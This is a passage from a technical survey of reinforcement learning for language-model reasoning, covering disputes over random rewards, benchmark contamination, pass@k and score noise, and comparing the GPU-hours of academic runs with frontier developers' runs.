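*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) went further and replaced the questions with random tokens, training models both with and without an added instruction to solve a mathematics problem. OLMo-2's accuracy differed sharply depending on whether the instruction was included, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The proposed explanation is that an instruction can prompt useful behaviour even without a real question, and some random updates then reinforce that behaviour.

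The base model's recovery from a bad prompt probably also explains part of the effect. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that Qwen's chat format lowers the base model's starting score. In Liu's table, removing that format raises MATH500 accuracy by 18.4 points without any training, close to the 21.4 points gained from random rewards. Recovery from a bad prompt would also explain why the fine-tuned Qwen model, which had already been trained on the format, gained so little.

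### Test problems in the pretraining data

Qwen may also have seen the test problems during training. *Checking the Checkers* reports that when models were given the first 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem and asked to complete it, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. On a new set of problems that Qwen couldn't have memorized, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The benefit of random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, which was held after Qwen2.5 came out.

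A model can know the text of a question without knowing its solution, but the two often appear together on the web. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues against contamination on the grounds that its training problems don't appear in the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. But a model can have memorized the test problems even if the training problems are new to it.

Most of the AIME scores for small replications come from the 2024 contest, which is older than Qwen2.5, so the base model may have memorized some of the problems. Comparisons between runs on the same base model remain useful, since they all start with the same memorized problems, if any. The absolute scores and the size of the gains are less reliable. Memorization is a poor explanation for the Countdown results, where a program can generate new puzzles, or for the gains of Mistral-Small-24B.

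### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems or makes it solve familiar ones more often. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. Suppose a base model solves one of two test problems 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

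| Answers per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is much better with one attempt, but the base model can solve more of the test if it gets enough attempts.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared the Qwen and Llama models from SimpleRL-Zoo with their base models on six sets of mathematics problems. The trained models solved more problems at small k, and the base models solved more at large k. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. ByteDance's model solved far more AIME problems than its base model at small k, but the base model overtook it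 as k increased.

With many attempts, a model may guess the right number by luck. Yue's group therefore read the reasoning for the GSM8K problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The base models also overtook the trained ones on programming problems, where lucky guesses are nearly impossible because an answer must pass a set of tests.

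The group compared six reinforcement-learning algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and ByteDance's version, and found little difference between them. With all six, the trained model's success rate on the first attempt was far below the base model's rate of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts. Distillation did let a model solve problems that its base model couldn't, since the teacher's answers can contain methods new to the student.

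Zeng and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. After training, Mistral-Small-24B's average score on the 2024 AIME and the 2023 AMC was 13 to 30 points above its base model's at every k up to 128. They take this as evidence that training improved the model's basic reasoning ability.

The two groups used the same training recipe, because Yue's group tested models that Zeng's group had released. They differed in the models and tests:

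| | Yue and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral-Small-24B |
| Mathematics tests | six sets | AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, 70 problems in total |
| Ahead at k = 128 | usually the base model | the trained model |

Mistral's responses rarely included checks of earlier steps before training, so training may have had more to add than it did for Qwen. Mistral's base version may also have failed for reasons unrelated to reasoning. If it found the solution to a hard problem 2% of the time but put the answer in readable form only 5% of the time, its chance of a readable correct answer would be 0.1% per attempt, or 12% over 128 attempts. Training that fixed only the format would raise the chance over 128 attempts to 92%. A large gap between the base and trained versions at k = 128 is therefore possible without any improvement in mathematics. But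 Llama 3.1 8B also had trouble with formatting, and its base version still caught up with the trained version in Yue's tests, so formatting may not be the whole explanation.

The disagreement matters little to someone who needs one good answer, since both groups found large gains at k = 1. It matters more when someone claims that a small run created a new ability, because a score averaged over single attempts can't support that claim.

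### Longer training and larger groups

Short training might explain why Yue's group found no new abilities. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) repeats the criticism that many studies stop after a few hundred steps, and argues that the range of problems a model can solve may first shrink and then expand. But ByteDance trained for 5,000 updates, and the base model still overtook the trained model at large k.

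ProRL, a method from NVIDIA, keeps training stable for thousands of steps. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), ordinary runs stall because the penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model grows until it outweighs the reward. ProRL periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, and resets the optimizer's running averages. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), performance on programming problems dropped sharply when a run was simply extended, and a reset allowed further progress.

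Even with these resets, ProRL plateaued after 3,000 steps on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training from that point on 64 H100s. One run kept ProRL's 16 answers per question, and another, called BroRL, used 512. Scores in the table are percentages.

| Run | Hours | H100-hours | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 |
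| ProRL, 225 more steps | 56.3 | 3,603 | 62.08 | 52.26 |
| ProRL, 535 more steps | 133.8 | 8,563 | 62.02 | 52.74 |
| BroRL, 107 more steps | 98.1 | 6,278 | 62.62 | 53.31 |
| BroRL, 191 more steps | 173.8 | 11,123 | 63.03 | 54.20 |

If a model solves a question 0.5% of the time, sampling 512 answers instead of 16 raises the chance of at least one correct answer from 8% to 92%. In NVIDIA's runs, the share of samples useful for training rose from 41% to 62% with the larger groups. Generation was also twice as fast per answer, but the complete run processed only about 1.5 times as many answers per hour because the rest of each step also took time.

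These results suggest that a plateau can come from the training settings rather than a limit of the base model. They are less useful for the pass@k dispute, because the scores measure success with a single answer. The gain was also expensive. BroRL added 1.34 points in mathematics using 11,123 H100-hours, which would cost about $28,000 at $2.49 per hour.

That excludes the first 3,000 steps, which would have taken 48,000 H100-hours at the continued ProRL run's rate of 16 H100-hours per step. They probably took fewer, because answers were then limited to 8,192 tokens, half the limit in the continuation. Either way, few university groups could repeat the full experiment, even with such a small model.

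### Changing a few tokens

Akgül and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning mostly selects among tokens that the base model already ranked as likely. They had three base models write answers to MATH-500 problems and checked, at every token, whether a trained version would have chosen a different one. In each of the four pairs they compared (one base model had two trained versions), the choices differed at only 1 to 4% of tokens. In nearly all of these cases, the trained model's choice was among the base model's five most likely tokens, and on average it was about the second most likely. The differences occurred mainly where the base model was uncertain about the next token.

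When the group replaced the base model's token with the trained model's at every disagreement, accuracy necessarily rose to exactly that of the trained model. Both models always chose their most likely token, so the replacements reproduced the trained model's answer word for word. In a more informative test, the group used the trained model's token only where the base model was uncertain. This matched the trained model's accuracy in one of four model pairs and came close in another.

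Small differences between tokens can still add up to a large difference between answers. In a 1,000-token answer, 2% is 20 tokens. If the base model gave each of those a probability of 20%, it would make all 20 choices about once in 10¹⁴ attempts. So a list of likely tokens can't prove that the base model could have solved the problem, though other routes may lead to the same result. Pass@k is a more direct test. The four pairs were also all Qwen models, tested on a benchmark that Qwen has partly memorized.

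The group built a cheap substitute for full training, ReasonMaxxer, on this idea:

1. The base model writes 20 answers to each of 150 problems.
2. The method keeps 50 problems that have both right and wrong answers, which gives 1,000 answers.
3. It finds the tokens where the base model was uncertain. Training makes those tokens more likely in correct answers and less likely in wrong ones.
4. At all other tokens, a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Only a small adapter changes.

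For Qwen2.5-7B, this cost $5, or under three GPU-hours on an RTX Pro 6000. The model averaged 47.2% over six tests, compared with 41.0% for SimpleRL-Zoo's model and 48.5% for Open-Reasoner-Zero's. For Qwen2.5-32B, this cost $25, and the model averaged 44.0%, compared with 40.9% for SimpleRL-Zoo's and 43.6% for Open-Reasoner-Zero's.

The method scores the model's own answers and weights them with GRPO's advantage formula, although Akgül's group calls it free of reinforcement learning. It omits the repeated generation of new answers, which takes most of the time in ordinary training. The result therefore suggests that one small batch can produce much of the gain on these tests.

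ReasonMaxxer doesn't show that a $25 run can replace the larger ones. Its comparison relies on the group's own retest, in which the other models scored far below their published results. ReasonMaxxer's adapters were trained with the prompts used in that retest, while the competing models were trained with different ones. Its 32-billion-parameter model reached 11.7% on the AIME, while Open-Reasoner-Zero reported 48.1% from the same base model. ReasonMaxxer may capture the part of the gain that comes from choosing familiar methods more consistently but miss what longer training adds.

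### A task the model never solved

If the base model never produces a correct answer, every advantage is zero and training can't begin. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied this case with a graph puzzle. Ten branches, each ten points long, lead out from a centre. The model gets a list of connections and must write the path from the centre to the end of a given branch. The starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never produced a correct path.

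They tried four training methods on four H100s, with a limit of 24 hours (96 H100-hours) or 1,000 steps, and let the slower two run about five times longer. All four scored zero:

- **Dr. GRPO** had no correct answers to reinforce.
- **VinePPO** scores each reasoning step by how much it raises the chance of success, which it estimates by finishing the answer several times from before and after the step. The chance was zero both times, so the difference was also zero.
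- **Progress rewards** make the same comparison but let a second model finish the answers. With second models that solved 65 or 85% of the puzzles, many steps did get a score, but the policy often fell into repeating the same words.
- **Best-of-N training** rewards a model for getting at least one of several attempts right. Large penalties for wrong answers made it unstable.

Adding easier puzzles solved the problem without any change to the algorithm. When half of the training puzzles had five branches of five points each, the model learned to solve the hard ones. Puzzles with only two branches didn't help, because the model learned to try two and then answer. Puzzles with branches of only two points didn't help either, because the model learned to look up the answer directly. A mixture of all the sizes worked, so a group doesn't have to know in advance which puzzles are useful.

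The experiment bears on the dispute over whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities. One of the second models trained only on the five-branch puzzles, yet it went from no observed successes on the ten-branch ones to solving about 65% of them. Reinforcement learning produced this gain, probably by making the model reliable at steps such as following a branch and returning to the centre. The base model might have found a solution in thousands of attempts, but it would be misleading to say it already had the ability in any practical sense. The experiment covers one artificial puzzle and one small model, and Prakash and Buvanesh leave open whether the approach works for mathematics or programming.

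### Noise in the scores

Many of the gains in dispute are small compared with the noise in the tests. The AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. For a model that averages 24%, the standard error of a single run can be as high as 7.8 points. Averaging over 32 runs reduces it to at most 1.4 points, which takes only 960 answers and no further training.

*SimpleRL-Zoo* gives both kinds of score for its trained models:

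| Trained model | Single run | Average of 32 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 20.0% | 15.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-7B | 40.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23.3% | 14.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 36.7% | 27.2% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 16.7% | 13.1% |

The single-run score is higher than the 32-run figure every time, which is unlikely to be chance alone. Zeng's group tested its models every five iterations, and choosing a version partly by its single-run score would favour lucky results. The group's averages over six tests use the single-run scores, and using the 32-run figures instead lowers the average gain of Qwen-2.5-Math-7B from 22.3 to 20.4 points.

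Sampling more answers doesn't remove the other sources of variation. Thirty problems are a small sample of mathematics, so a model may do better or worse on another year's contest. A second training run with a different random seed, which changes the order of questions and the sampled answers, may also end at a different score. BroRL, for example, scored 0.33 points higher than ProRL across more than 10,000 test results, with a standard error of about 0.07. That makes it very likely that the final BroRL model is better than the final ProRL model, but it is much weaker evidence that the method would win again in new training runs, because the test compares only one run of each.

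Grading rules can also make a model gain or lose points without choosing a different answer. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), which examines how much of the gain outside mathematics comes from answer format, describes one such rule in Qwen2.5-Math's testing code. When the correct answer is a letter from A to E and the program hasn't extracted a letter, it looks for one elsewhere in the text.

The re-evaluations of 2025 and 2026 found that changes in prompts and grading could shift scores by as much as many reported gains. One untrained model averaged between 0 and 38% depending on which of Liu's prompts was used, and when Akgül's group retested SimpleRL-Zoo on Qwen-2.5-7B, the gain fell from 14.9 to 5.9 points. The most convincing evidence that a small run taught the model something is therefore a gain over the base model's score with its best prompt, averaged over many answers, on problems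 written after the base model's release. Repeating the training with random rewards would show how much of that gain depends on rewarding correct answers, but for SimpleRL-Zoo's 7-billion-parameter recipe it would take another 240 H100-hours.

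## How far academic runs are from frontier runs in GPU-hours

A server with eight H100s supplies 240 GPU-hours in 30 hours, but many university researchers have nothing that large to themselves. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing.

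### What academic groups can use

Published papers give the same number. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined papers on large pretrained models that eight conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs. The mean was 46, because a few papers used very large clusters. The study also surveyed 229 first authors, whose median project lasted 123 days. Four GPUs running continuously for that long would supply about 11,800 GPU-hours. The most common chip was the A100, so this is equivalent to 3,700 to 7,400 H100-hours. SimpleRL-Zoo's 32-billion-parameter run took only 2,304 H100-hours, but four A100s don't have enough memory for it.

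A group with four GPUs is likely to choose projects that fit on them, so a median of four GPUs doesn't mean that four were enough for what researchers wanted to study.

University computing centres add some capacity. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports an average of 355 GPUs for every 1,000 active users in 2024, mostly A100s. An equal share would give each user about 3,100 A100-hours a year, or 970 to 1,940 H100-hours. That would be enough for four to eight runs of SimpleRL-Zoo's 7-billion-parameter recipe. Many users don't need GPUs, so those who do can get more than an equal share.

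Researchers in the United States can also apply for time on shared national machines. ACCESS, a programme of the National Science Foundation (NSF), grants small requests quickly and large ones after a competitive review. The pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. The NSF's current award for ACCESS ends in 2027. In September 2026 the agency awarded $35 million for a centre that will run a permanent NAIRR, and the centre is still deciding how the permanent version will work. According to Allen and Taufer, researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on the national machines between 2014 and 2023.

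Some European machines are large enough for much bigger runs. The UK's Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each with a GPU of the H100's generation. R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours would occupy the whole machine for less than a day. JUPITER, in Germany, has about 24,000 of the same chips. Scientists from many fields share both machines, so each group's allocation limits how large its runs can be.

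For a single research group, an eight-GPU server is a more realistic comparison. Running nonstop, it supplies 8 × 8,760 = 70,080 GPU-hours a year. SimpleRL-Zoo's 7-billion-parameter run would use 0.3% of that. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would take about 17 months on the server, if the model fit in its memory.

### What routine runs take in 2026

Many recent small runs take between 10 and 300 GPU-hours. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (Cao and Xie, 2026) reports some of the lowest totals, 8.1 to 18.0 H100-hours for 80 training steps. Cao and Xie trained a model with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters to summarize a second model's unfinished reasoning. The second model then continues from the summary instead of the full text.

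The summaries are limited to 512 tokens, so this training has no long rollouts. The most compute-intensive run still used about 3.2 GPU-seconds per summary, three times what SimpleRL-Zoo's 7-billion-parameter run used per rollout. The reward is probably the main reason, because the second model has to calculate how well each summary lets it predict eight stored continuations of the original reasoning. One of the run's three GPUs did only this scoring. About 12% of the run's GPU-hours also fell outside the measured training steps, while the job was still occupying the GPUs.

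GPU-hours can be a poor measure of how much computation a run performs. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a GRPO run on a model with about 3 billion parameters reserved eight GPUs for 5.7 hours, or 46 GPU-hours. It generated 19,200 answers containing 14.3 million tokens and performed 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which would take one H100 about seven minutes at its rated speed. Each step had only 64 answers, or eight per GPU, which makes decoding inefficient. The GPUs may also have spent part of each step waiting for an outside language model to score the answers.

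Training a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters usually takes more GPU-hours. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) estimates 152 H200-hours for GRPO training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 136 to 158 for each of five variants of the algorithm. These estimates come from timing 100 steps on eight H200s and multiplying by nine, so the true totals are higher if answers get longer after the first 100 steps. The runs also reserved about 100 gigabytes of memory or more on each GPU, so a group with 80-gigabyte H100s would have to change the settings.

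In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026; not the SimpleRL-Zoo group) trained existing reasoning models to give shorter answers. Runs on eight H100s ranged from 9 hours 10 minutes (73 GPU-hours) for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 38 hours 20 minutes (307 GPU-hours) for one with 8 billion. One version of the method cut the average answer of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 6,252 tokens to 1,476, with about the same accuracy.

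At the upper end, each run in *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used four H200s for 60 to 72 hours, or 240 to 288 GPU-hours. Some of the models learned to repair software over as many as 35 turns, and others learned to answer questions about images. The method adds a second task to GRPO, in which the model picks which of two similar contexts supports a given answer.

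Short responses help keep the GPU-hours down in these runs. Zeng, Hua and colleagues capped each response at 4,096 tokens during training, as did Xu's group. R1-Zero's limit was 8 times as high at first and 16 times as high later. A group studying very long reasoning couldn't assume that a 7-billion-parameter run would need only 300 GPU-hours.

### From one run to a whole study

A paper needs more than one run. Xu's group reports results for four base models, each trained with ordinary GRPO and with the new method. The group also varied the weight of the second task, the share of training data for it, and the limit on answer length. Counting each reported setting once gives at least 20 runs:

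| Experiments | Runs | H200-hours per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, two 8B models | 6 | 288 | 1,728 |
| Images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8 | 240 | 1,920 |
| Images, Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 288 | 1,728 |
| All | 20 | | 5,376 |

On the group's four-GPU server, 5,376 GPU-hours would take eight weeks. This total excludes any failed runs and other comparisons in which the group used the same extra data differently. Xu and colleagues say they tested no model with 10 billion parameters or more because their computing resources were limited.

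Repeating runs with different random seeds further multiplies the compute needed. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compares two training methods on models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using 12 to 36 seeds for each setting. Its runs averaged only 0.45 to 2.5 hours each, but comparing both methods across nine settings took 396 runs and about 340 hours of training, excluding control experiments.

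With 24 seeds, the standard error of an average is about a fifth of the standard deviation between single runs. Comparing two versions of SimpleRL-Zoo's 7-billion-parameter recipe with 24 seeds each would take 48 runs, or 11,520 H100-hours, slightly more than Meta used for one of its 32-billion-parameter runs. An eight-GPU server would need 60 days.

Meta's six 32-billion-parameter runs without tools took 67,584 H100-hours, which would occupy an eight-GPU server for nearly a year. The corresponding experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model should have used far less compute, but the amount is unclear. A table from Zheng and colleagues lists 32 GPUs and about 19 hours per run, or about 608 GPU-hours for one run and 3,648 for six. Their description of the training gives 32 nodes instead. If each node has eight GPUs, the six runs took about 29,000 GPU-hours.

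Testing can also take a lot of GPU time. Cao and Xie generated 7,040 answers with each method to measure accuracy with budgets of up to 128,000 tokens. When answers were generated one at a time on an H100, an ordinary answer that used the full budget took 17.1 minutes, so about 63 of them would take as much GPU time as the longest training run. Generating answers in large batches takes much less GPU time per answer, and many answers end early, but a compute budget still needs to cover testing as well as training.

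Published totals therefore tend to understate the compute that a similar project would need. Zeng, Hua and colleagues, for example, exclude failed exploratory runs from their figures. Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with what the first authors told them, and found that 46% of the authors had used more GPUs than their papers stated, while 15% had used fewer. Some authors explained that they had left experiments out of the final paper or had reported only the setup that ran most of the experiments. Only about one in six papers states how many GPUs it used at all.

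### The largest runs with published figures

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning for MiniMax's open-weight reasoning model took three weeks on 512 H800s, which would cost $534,700 to rent. The run used about 258,000 GPU-hours, 2.6 times as many as R1-Zero. The model has 456 billion parameters and uses 46 billion for each token. MiniMax gave it further pretraining and supervised fine-tuning first, so this was not zero RL.

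*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining. If this refers to V3's original pretraining, post-training took more than 266,000 H800-hours. Reinforcement learning probably accounts for most of this, but the figure may include other stages. For the earlier R1-Zero, the corresponding share was less than 4%.

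A run can be large even if the model is small. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), usually called ScaleRL, includes a run of 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters.

The table lists these runs roughly in order of GPU-hours. Figures marked "calculated" are the public number of GPUs multiplied by the public running time.

| Run | Parameters | Chip | GPU-hours | Basis |
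|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | 3 billion | H100 (assumed) | up to 12 | estimated from the $30 claim |
| Cao and Xie | 1.7 and 4 billion | H100 | 8 to 18 | reported |
| *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety* | 3 billion | – | 46 | reported |
| Open-RS | 1.5 billion | A40 | 96 | reported |
| *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* | 7 billion | H200 | 152 | estimated from 100 steps |
| Zeng, Hua and colleagues | 1.5 to 8 billion | H100 | 73 to 307 | calculated |
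| SimpleRL-Zoo | 7 billion | H100 | 240 | calculated |
| Xu and colleagues | 7 and 8 billion | H200 | 240 to 288 | reported |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 32 billion | H100 | 2,304 | calculated |
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | A100 | 3,800 | reported |
| Zheng and colleagues, without tools | 32 billion | H100 | 11,264 | calculated |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 32 billion | H100 | 31,000 to 55,000 | estimated |
| ScaleRL | 8 billion | GB200 | 100,000 | reported |
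| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 671 billion | H800 | 101,000 | reported |
| MiniMax-M1 | 456 billion | H800 | 258,000 | calculated |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, all post-training | 671 billion | H800 | over 266,000 | estimated |

The runs used chips that differ too much to rank their GPU-hours exactly, but the main gaps between runs are much larger than any conversion factor between chips. MiniMax-M1 took about 1,000 times as many GPU-hours as a routine 7-billion-parameter run.

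The table also shows that model size is a poor guide to how many GPU-hours a run needs. ScaleRL's model is about the same size as the smaller SimpleRL-Zoo model, but training it took over 400 times as many GPU-hours. The total depends at least as much on how many answers the model generates and how long they are.

### What developers of closed models have disclosed

OpenAI and xAI have described their reinforcement learning compute only in relative terms. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it said it had increased training compute by another order of magnitude while scaling up reinforcement learning. Its charts compared o3 with o1, which suggests that o3's training used roughly ten times as much compute as o1's, but the amount used for o1 isn't public.

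xAI's presentation of Grok 4, in July 2025, showed about as much compute going to reinforcement learning as to pretraining. The company also said that it had used Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs. Epoch AI estimates the total for Grok 4's training at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Together, these two pieces of information allow a rough calculation of the gap. Both are uncertain, since Epoch AI's figure is an outside estimate and a company's launch presentation isn't a technical report.

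### An illustration with Grok 4

Suppose that half of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP went into reinforcement learning and that the hardware ran at 30% of an H100's peak speed:

- **Compute for reinforcement learning:** 0.5 × 5 × 10²⁶ = 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
- **Work per H100-hour:** 0.30 × 989 × 10¹² × 3,600 ≈ 1.07 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.
- **GPU-hours:** 2.5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 1.07 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 230 million.

This is over 2,000 times R1-Zero's total, about 900 times MiniMax-M1's and about a million times that of a 240-GPU-hour academic run. An eight-GPU server would need 3,300 years to supply that many GPU-hours, and the JUPITER supercomputer would need a little over a year with no other users. At $2 per GPU-hour, renting the GPUs would cost about $470 million.

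Both assumptions could be wrong by a large factor. An efficiency of 30% is ordinary for pretraining but high for reinforcement learning, since R1-Zero's training reached only about 3.5%, counted the same way. xAI's presentation supports a share of about half, but xAI might have counted compute differently from Epoch AI. The table gives H100-hours for other combinations of efficiency and share.

| Share of the compute that went into reinforcement learning | At 3.5% of peak | At 10% of peak | At 30% of peak |
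|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 million | 140 million | 47 million |
| 25% | 1.0 billion | 350 million | 120 million |
| 50% | 2.0 billion | 700 million | 230 million |

The size of Colossus makes the highest figures unlikely. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 less than five months later. In that time, 200,000 GPUs could supply about 680 million GPU-hours, even if they did nothing else. At 30% efficiency, half of the compute would take the cluster 49 days, which is plausible. At R1-Zero's efficiency it would take almost 14 months. Either xAI used its hardware much better than DeepSeek did, or reinforcement learning had a smaller share of the total. (xAI could also have started the work before February, or used newer chips for part of it, so 680 million isn't a strict limit.)

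Without the two highest figures, the range is 47 million to 700 million H100-hours. That is about 460 to 7,000 times R1-Zero's training and 200,000 to 3 million times a run of 240 GPU-hours. The lowest estimate is more than 170 times the largest open-weight run in the earlier table.

The gap in FLOP is larger than the gap in GPU-hours because the illustration assumes that xAI got several times more arithmetic out of each GPU-hour. The illustration's 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is about 19,000 times the roughly 1.3 × 10²² FLOP needed to train R1-Zero, and about 5 million times the roughly 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for SimpleRL-Zoo's 7-billion-parameter run.

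Grok 4 is also no longer a recent model. Allen and Taufer estimate that the training compute of notable AI models doubles about every five months. If reinforcement learning compute grew at the same rate, a leading model in October 2026 would use eight times as much as Grok 4, or nearly 2 billion H100-hours on the main assumptions. No developer has confirmed such a figure, and reinforcement learning compute may grow at a different rate from total training compute. But a university that can't replace its hardware would fall further behind on this trend, because training compute at the frontier would grow almost 150-fold over a three-year grant.

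### What the GPU-hour gap leaves out

A small server can't replace a large cluster by running for the same number of GPU-hours. MiniMax's 512 GPUs had about 41,000 gigabytes of total memory, while a server with eight H100s has 640. Even if such a server could train MiniMax-M1, the 258,000 GPU-hours would take 3.7 years instead of three weeks. With a three-week run, the MiniMax team could look at the result, change a setting and start again within a month.

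Training agents also requires software environments, which GPU-hours don't measure. In Meta's command-line experiments, the model worked in isolated environments rented from Modal, a cloud company. A rollout could last up to 72 turns, and each environment had 1 to 8 gigabytes of memory. A company that trains agents for many kinds of work has to build or buy many such environments, and write tests that are hard to pass without doing the task.

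Even small runs can depend on paid services, which GPU-hours don't include. Xu's group sent about 10,000 requests to GPT-5.4, a commercial OpenAI model, and about 10,000 to an image-editing model to build its training data. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety*, an outside model scored the answers, with two requests for some of them, and the cost isn't available.

GPU-hours for reinforcement learning also exclude pretraining, which accounts for half of Grok 4's compute in the illustration. A university group that starts from a downloaded model can skip pretraining but can't change how it was done. To test whether a certain kind of pretraining data makes reinforcement learning work better, the group would have to pretrain its own models.

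Staff time is harder to compare. In Hao's survey, the median project had four contributors. Four people working for the median length of 123 days would put in at most 1.3 person-years, and less if they also teach or take courses. Frontier developers employ specialists for the generation software, training software and environments, while a university group has to cover all three with a few people.

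Getting GPU time also takes work. Allen and Taufer argue that the burden of applying for resources falls most heavily on researchers at universities with few support staff. The NSF's funding rate dropped from 26% to 19% in the 2025 fiscal year, so a grant now takes more than five proposals on average, up from about four. Researchers at companies may also compete for GPUs, but they don't usually have to write grant proposals to get them.

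### Where the gap looks larger than it is

The compute needed to reach a given score falls quickly, so a university can later match a developer's result with fewer GPU-hours. In 2025, SimpleRL-Zoo used 2,304 H100-hours to bring a 32-billion-parameter model to 27% on the 2024 AIME. In tests by Zeng, Hua and colleagues, a newer Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 30% on the 2025 AIME before the group trained it. The two contests are different, and each has only 30 problems, so a difference of a few points means little. Still, a group can now download a model one-eighth the size that does about as well, and use its own GPU-hours to improve it.

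Much of that saving comes from training that somebody else had already done, since the newer Qwen model could reason when the group downloaded it. Faster chips and methods that waste fewer rollouts do reduce the real cost, but faster chips also distort the comparison. An hour on a GB200 does more work than an hour on an H100, so a run can use fewer GPU-hours without using less compute.

A frontier developer's total also covers much more than a typical academic experiment. A general-purpose model has to handle mathematics, programming, tools and ordinary conversation, and its developer may train on all of them in one run, while a university group can study one at a time. If reinforcement learning for mathematics made up a tenth of the 230 million GPU-hours, an academic mathematics run would be compared with 23 million GPU-hours, which is still nearly 100,000 times 240.

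Most academic groups want to answer questions about training, such as whether a critic improves it or a format reward harms it, rather than build a frontier model. They need enough GPU-hours to train several times with and without the critic or reward, on a model that can learn the task. The 396 runs behind *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* averaged less than an hour each. The comparison with Grok 4 matters for such a study only if the answer changes between a few hundred GPU-hours and a few hundred million.

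## Whether findings from small runs hold at large scale

A small run can guide a large one if results change predictably with compute. Developers already plan pretraining this way, using formulas fitted to smaller runs. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar formula for reinforcement learning. The study, done largely at Meta, took over 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200s, about four times as many hours as R1-Zero's training. A server with eight of those chips would need nearly six years to do the same work.

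### An S-shaped curve

The group held back 1,000 mathematics problems from the training set. Every 100 steps, the model answered each of them 16 times, and the group recorded the share of correct answers. It then fitted this curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. The other three numbers come from the fit:

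- **A** is the ceiling, the pass rate that the run would approach with unlimited compute.
- **C_mid** is the number of GPU-hours after which the model has made half of its total gain.
- **B** sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

For the group's standard run on a model with 8 billion parameters, A was 0.61, C_mid was 2,542 GPU-hours and B was 1.92. On that curve, the model makes half of its gain in 2,542 GPU-hours, 79% with twice that compute and 93% with four times as much. If B were 1, the last two figures would be 67% and 80%. Changing the model, the set of problems or the recipe can change the ceiling, A.

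### How well early training predicted the rest

In the longest run, the group fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict scores over the next 50,000. The measured scores stayed close to the prediction. The method also worked for Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion parameters per token. There, the group fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted scores up to 45,000.

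These predictions are less impressive than the GPU-hours make them seem, because most of the learning had already happened. On the fitted curve for the longest run, the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% by 100,000. The predicted improvement over the second half was therefore 5% of the total gain, or at most 3 percentage points.

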